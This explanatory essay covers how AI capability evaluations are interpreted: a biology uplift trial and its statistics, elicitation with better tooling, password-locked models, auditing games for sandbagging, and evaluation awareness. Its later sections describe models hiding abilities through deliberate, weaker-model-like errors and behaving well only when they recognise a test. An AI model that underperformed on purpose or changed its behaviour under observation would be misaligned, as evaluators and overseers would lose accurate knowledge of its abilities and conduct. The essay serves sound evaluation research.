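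Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimate that people with AI models would succeed 1.42 times as often as people without them on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32. People with AI models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked stages. This is weaker evidence than leads at 21 independent stages would be, because people who pass an early stage are more likely to reach later ones.

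### Why a trial finds no difference

The trial's result needs the same scrutiny as a benchmark score, because at least four explanations predict it. The lack of significant help in the laboratory does not by itself show that the examination, on which a model beat 94% of virologists, was misleading.

| Explanation | Relevant evidence from the trial | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Models gave no uplift | Completion rates were almost equal, but most partial results favoured models | See whether the partial advantage disappears in a larger trial |
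| Too few people took part | Only nine people completed the sequence | Recruit several times as many |
| The work was too hard for nearly everyone | About 94% failed to complete the sequence | Add a group that a human expert guides |
| The users were inexperienced | They had four hours of training in using models | Add a group with long practice |

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the rate they saw without models, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

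Four of the nine people who finished came from the group with models. The chance of that split is about 25% if models made no difference, 11% if they doubled the odds, and 4% if they tripled them. The likelihood ratio favours no effect over a doubling by only 2.4 to 1, and over a tripling by about 6 to 1. The result is useful evidence against a very large uplift but provides little evidence about a moderate one.

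Sample size is the simplest of these problems to fix. Doubling the odds would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%. A trial would need roughly 315 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting that rise with a one-sided test at the usual 5% level. With the 0.005 threshold, it would need about 600. Easier tasks or more time would also help, because uplift is hard to measure when nearly everyone in both groups fails.

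The trial offers mixed evidence about users' inexperience. Forty per cent of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failing experiment might have brought better advice. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed demonstrations more than text. However, people who used the models more heavily did no better at cell culture, though this is hard to interpret because those who were struggling may have asked more questions. Some failures also came from the models. On another task, they often gave wrong information, so although people with models asked for their first materials sooner, they were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

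A larger trial with four groups could separate the explanations. As in the original trial, one group would have only the internet and another would have models and brief training. A third would have models and several weeks' practice using them on unrelated laboratory problems. The fourth would send questions to a human expert, who would reply in the same chat window. If even the expert's group rarely finished, the work would be too hard to learn from written advice in the time allowed. If the expert's group did well and only the practised model users came close to it, the problem in the original trial would be that participants didn't know how to get good help from the models. If the expert's group did well and neither group with models beat the internet-only group, the problem would be the models themselves. Specialists could also grade the advice in the chat logs to show whether people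 had received wrong answers or had failed to apply right ones.

An uplift would also be hidden if people in the control group secretly used AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that people may use models after hours and that search engines increasingly contain AI. Hong and colleagues blocked such tools during sessions. Four of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI to study, and excluding them did not change any conclusion.

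*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a pilot, argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies and that researchers should instead describe in detail how a model changes what people do. Description is the better way to find out which step failed, as the medical transcripts show. But a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release also needs to know how large the effect is, which description alone can't provide.

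### How developers combine the evidence

The laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025, with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available partway through. No laboratory trial of similar size with models from 2026 appears to have been published, so there is no direct evidence on whether the result still holds.

The gap matters more than it used to, according to one of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026). When models did worse than experts on biology examinations, developers could use the low scores to help rule out danger, because a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to guide a beginner through the work. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so developers can no longer use the scores that way, and high scores aren't enough to show that the danger is real.

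Developers therefore use several kinds of evidence in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. A card that Anthropic published in February 2026 includes virology questions, trials that measure how much a model helps people with virology protocols, and red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. The questions test the model's knowledge, the trials test whether people can get that knowledge from the model and use it in a plan, and the experts judge how useful that help would be in practice.

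These measures can disagree about how much a new model has improved. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 57.4% on the virology test, about the same as earlier models or slightly better. But in the virology uplift trial, people using it averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. If those second-hand figures are right, the test score barely reflected an improvement that still mattered to users. The uplift trial assessed only plans, however, and the trial by Hong and colleagues shows how much can go wrong after the planning stage.

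The final judgement is qualitative. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Three months earlier, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Mythos 5 couldn't replace those experts either, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models.

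The positive finding for Mythos 5.1 is compatible with the laboratory trial because it concerns a much newer model, and because a developer may reasonably treat a capability as present before anyone has demonstrated it in a laboratory. But the finding is a claim about what people could achieve, and the closest published laboratory test of that used models more than a year older.

METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether the faster tests that developers run on each model still predict anything. Trials are too slow to run on every model, because developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four leading models came out while the 2025 trial was under way. Money is a lesser obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench,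 another biology benchmark. The proposal depends on developers being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial reveals a problem, which isn't possible once anyone can download the model.

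## Low scores: inability, weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance

A developer that uses a low score to rule out danger has to assume that the test brought out what the model could do. Inferring ability from a high score doesn't require that assumption, because if a model writes a program that passes sound tests, the model and its harness can produce that program, whether by skill or from memory. When the program fails, the model may lack the skill, or it may have failed because of the prompt, the tools or bad luck.

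Repeating a test makes it less likely that a model fails only by bad luck. A model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts at an item will still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. More attempts would show whether it ever succeeds under those conditions, but not whether it would succeed under others. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against treating a single failed item as a lack of capability, because unstable output, ambiguous wording or a misread answer could also cause the failure. It defines a capability as a consistent pattern over groups of similar items. Grouping items averages out random errors but not systematic ones, such as those caused by a confusing shared prompt.

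### What it means for a model to try

In a long-standing philosophical analysis, a person can do something if they would do it when they tried. One account applies this to machine learning models, holding that a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions (such as the prompt and the settings), it reliably succeeds when it tries. "Trying" here means only that the output is best explained as directed at the task, and implies nothing about intentions.

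Evaluators can alter a question to check whether a model's answer depends on what was asked. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. Its answer should change if 23 becomes 24, but not if the plus sign becomes the word "plus". If the prompt had told the model to answer 57 to everything, the first change would have no effect, so the correct answer would not be evidence that the model can add. A model that refuses every sum also fails the first check, so its refusals aren't evidence that it can't add. The evaluator discards such answers and judges the model on the rest.

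Checking whether a model's answer changes with the numbers but not with the wording doesn't work well if the model gets answers wrong on purpose. Suppose a model works out each sum and then adds one. It answers 58 for 23 + 34, changes to 59 when 23 becomes 24, and stays at 58 when only the wording changes. It passes both parts of the check, so the evaluator would record an honest attempt that failed. An evaluator who noticed that the answers were always wrong by exactly one would realize that the model must be able to add. But if the model deliberately makes the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model, there may be no pattern to notice.

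The phrase "some set of background conditions" also makes inability very hard to establish, because an untried prompt might work. Taken literally, it is too generous, because a model would count as able even if the prompt contained the answers. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts only "reasonable" prompts, which don't supply the ability. In a test of translating French words, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

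### The same models with better tools

In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, then retested key models. It reports that performance improved "significantly". The models had not changed, so their earlier scores had understated what they could do. Epoch AI's change log does not give the size of the improvement or separate the effects of the three upgrades. Some of the gain may come from repaired test environments rather than better elicitation.

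In the new set-up, a model can run commands and use editing tools in the styles two leading developers use. After each step, the set-up shows the model how much of its token budget remains. The model can use 2 million new tokens and reread another 20 million from a cache, and if it exceeds either limit, it has to submit its work as it stands. Epoch AI has seen models reach these limits only in unusual cases, such as getting stuck in a loop, so the limits probably explain few of the remaining failures.

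On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the findings of published papers, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark's standard harness and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The older Opus 4.1 scored 51% with the standard harness and lower with Claude Code. Judged by the standard harness alone, the newer model would have seemed worse at this work.

*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), also reports that GPT-5.4 models did better on that benchmark with Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, than with a harness that offered only a command line. A low score is therefore weak evidence of inability if the evaluator hasn't tried the tools that the model's developer built for it.

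### Hiding a known ability

Better tools can show that an earlier score was too low, but not how much ability remains hidden, because nobody knows the true level. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to answer like a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password served as the ceiling. The researchers then tried to reach that score without the password by fine-tuning the models (training them further) on a small set of examples.

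The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters. A single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on writing code and on competition mathematics, but MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a single letter gives a model much less to learn from than a full written solution. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also recovered hidden performance in the others.

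The locked models recovered only part of their performance when the demonstrations were poor or hard to imitate. When models had to explain a fault in code, they never reached the ceiling, probably because they couldn't reproduce the reference explanations well. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, lifted the locked models above Llama 7B's own level but often left them far below the ceiling. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their result weakens the conclusions of such tests.

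Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, recovered most of the hidden performance on code. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model's answers were so poor that training had few correct ones to reward. An evaluator testing for an ability beyond human skill would have no good demonstrations to train on, and the model might never show the ability unprompted, which would leave reinforcement learning with nothing to reward.

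These experiments may make recovery look easier than it would be in practice. The researchers trained each model to use the ability whenever it saw the password, which may have made the ability easier to recover. In a toy task, small networks locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as networks locked afterwards. A model could also hide an ability for more complicated reasons than a missing password.

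### Searching for underperformance

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models were hiding an ability, but a real evaluator would not. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether evaluators could identify such models. "Sandbagging" means concealing an ability during a test.

One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were harmless. Two of the harmless models had odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning. A second team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models without training any of the five, and another 80 when it could train them. The table shows how confident the second team was that each model was sandbagging.

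| Model | What it did | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on computer security tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

A verdict counted as correct if it put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger, or at 50% or less for a harmless model. By this standard, the second team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second, while tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average in each phase. Taylor and colleagues think the team exaggerated its confidence to meet the thresholds, so the percentages aren't reliable as probabilities.

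Reading the models' answers misled the team. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of an honest weaker model, while an automated reader flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% as suspicious because it was so close to half. Yew was a copy of the small model the team used as a trusted comparison, padded to appear larger. The team expected more from a model of its apparent size and mistook its real limitations for sandbagging.

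Changing the prompt worked no better, because harmless models often improved as much as the sandbaggers did, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task, such as Bible verses.

Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, did better. A probe for deception gave consistently high readings on Cedar. But probes also reacted to harmless habits, such as Baobab's overuse of double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

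The most effective method was to fine-tune a model on one correct demonstration of the task being tested. This exposed Cedar. It would also have exposed Oak, but the team ran out of time to try it on the security tasks, and Taylor and colleagues confirmed this only after the game. Training on a different task helped against Cedar's broad sandbagging but would not have been reliable against a model like Oak, which sandbagged on one kind of task. Training the models to refuse less had no effect on either sandbagger.

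Even this method produced false alarms. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the team kept suspecting it. False alarms matter more when sandbagging is rare. Suppose 5% of models sandbag, and one demonstration produces a large gain in 95% of sandbaggers and 20% of harmless models. The likelihood ratio is 4.75, so a large gain raises the odds that a model is sandbagging from 1:19 to 1:4. Four out of five models with a large gain would be harmless.

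An evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be can fine-tune every model on a demonstration and use the higher score, without deciding whether the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now, but their evidence is limited. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same original model, only one team searched for them, and all the tasks had clear right answers. The models were also trained directly to sandbag. A model that chose to sandbag by its own reasoning might reveal this in what it wrote, or it might resist the fine-tuning.

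### Recovered ability or new ability

A higher score after fine-tuning could mean that the model learned something new or that it already had the ability and training brought it out. The amount of training data helps distinguish these explanations. One worked solution can't teach a model enough mathematics to solve thousands of different problems, so a large jump after one example suggests that most of the ability was already there.

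When there are more examples, their content matters. In the MMLU experiment, each answer was one of four letters, so it carried at most two bits of information. A few hundred such answers can't supply the facts needed for the roughly 3,000 questions that Greenblatt and colleagues kept for testing, but they could teach a model how to present its answers.

A single training example can also reveal the solution. In Taylor and colleagues' game, one task was to win or draw at noughts and crosses against a program that always replied to the same moves in the same way. After training on one winning game, most models, including harmless ones, scored close to 100% because they could repeat the moves from that game.

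A control model shows how much the same training helps a model that isn't hiding anything:

hidden ability ≈ tested model's gain − control model's gain

If the tested model rises from 40% to 70% and the control from 40% to 50%, the estimate of deliberate underperformance is 20 points. The other 10 points may come from new knowledge or ordinary elicitation, such as learning the answer format. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the two models match, and harmless models in the game responded quite differently to the same treatment.

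A raw gain in score can be much larger than the amount a model was hiding. Training Oak on one demonstration raised its score on the security tasks by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13. Part of the excess may come from how Taylor and colleagues measured the gain. They trained each model repeatedly on the demonstration and kept the version that improved most on the test, which tends to inflate the gains of both sandbagging and harmless models.

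Improvement on other tasks doesn't show that a model was sandbagging either. Training that removes a sandbagger's habit might improve its scores everywhere, but a harmless model can also improve on tasks it hasn't practised. When Taylor and colleagues trained their trusted comparison model on one coding demonstration, it gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks, as much as it gained from training on those tasks directly.

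### Good behaviour and the recognition of a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could underperform, or behave well, only during tests. If it refuses a harmful request in a safety test, it may refuse such requests everywhere, or it may have refused because it recognised the test. Good behaviour in a safety test is therefore ambiguous, like failure in a capability test.

Good results are more informative when tests are harder to recognise. Suppose one model behaves well 95% of the time in any setting, while another does so 95% of the time when it recognises a test and 20% of the time otherwise. If the second model recognises nine tests in ten, it will behave well in 87.5% of them, so the first model is only 1.1 times as likely to produce a good result. If the second model recognises two in ten, it will behave well in 35%, and the first model is 2.7 times as likely to produce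 a good result.

There is evidence that models represent the difference between tests and ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that a simple probe could tell the two apart using a model's internal activity, although nobody had trained the model to make the distinction. The paper suggests that models may easily identify current tests for deception as artificial. However, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that it affects what the model does. A probe may also rely on a shortcut, such as a difference in style between test prompts and ordinary ones.

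*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) examined whether six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters internally represented being tested, whether they mentioned it in their output, and whether steering changed their behaviour. Steering pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, here towards or away from the representation of being tested. The three effects did not reliably occur together. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model hasn't recognised a test just because it doesn't mention one.

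The paper also compared versions of the Olmo model from successive stages of training. The representation was already present after general training on text. It grew stronger when the developers trained the model on example responses and then stayed about the same, but the effect of steering kept growing at every stage. The strength of the representation is therefore a poor predictor of how much the model's behaviour will change with steering.

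As with ablation, a change in behaviour after steering may come from general damage. Evaluators could check by steering the model away from "being tested" in two sets of safety tests, one obviously artificial and one that the model already treats as ordinary use. If the model behaves well because it recognises the artificial tests, its behaviour should get worse in those tests and change little in the others. If its behaviour gets equally worse in both, general damage is the more likely cause.
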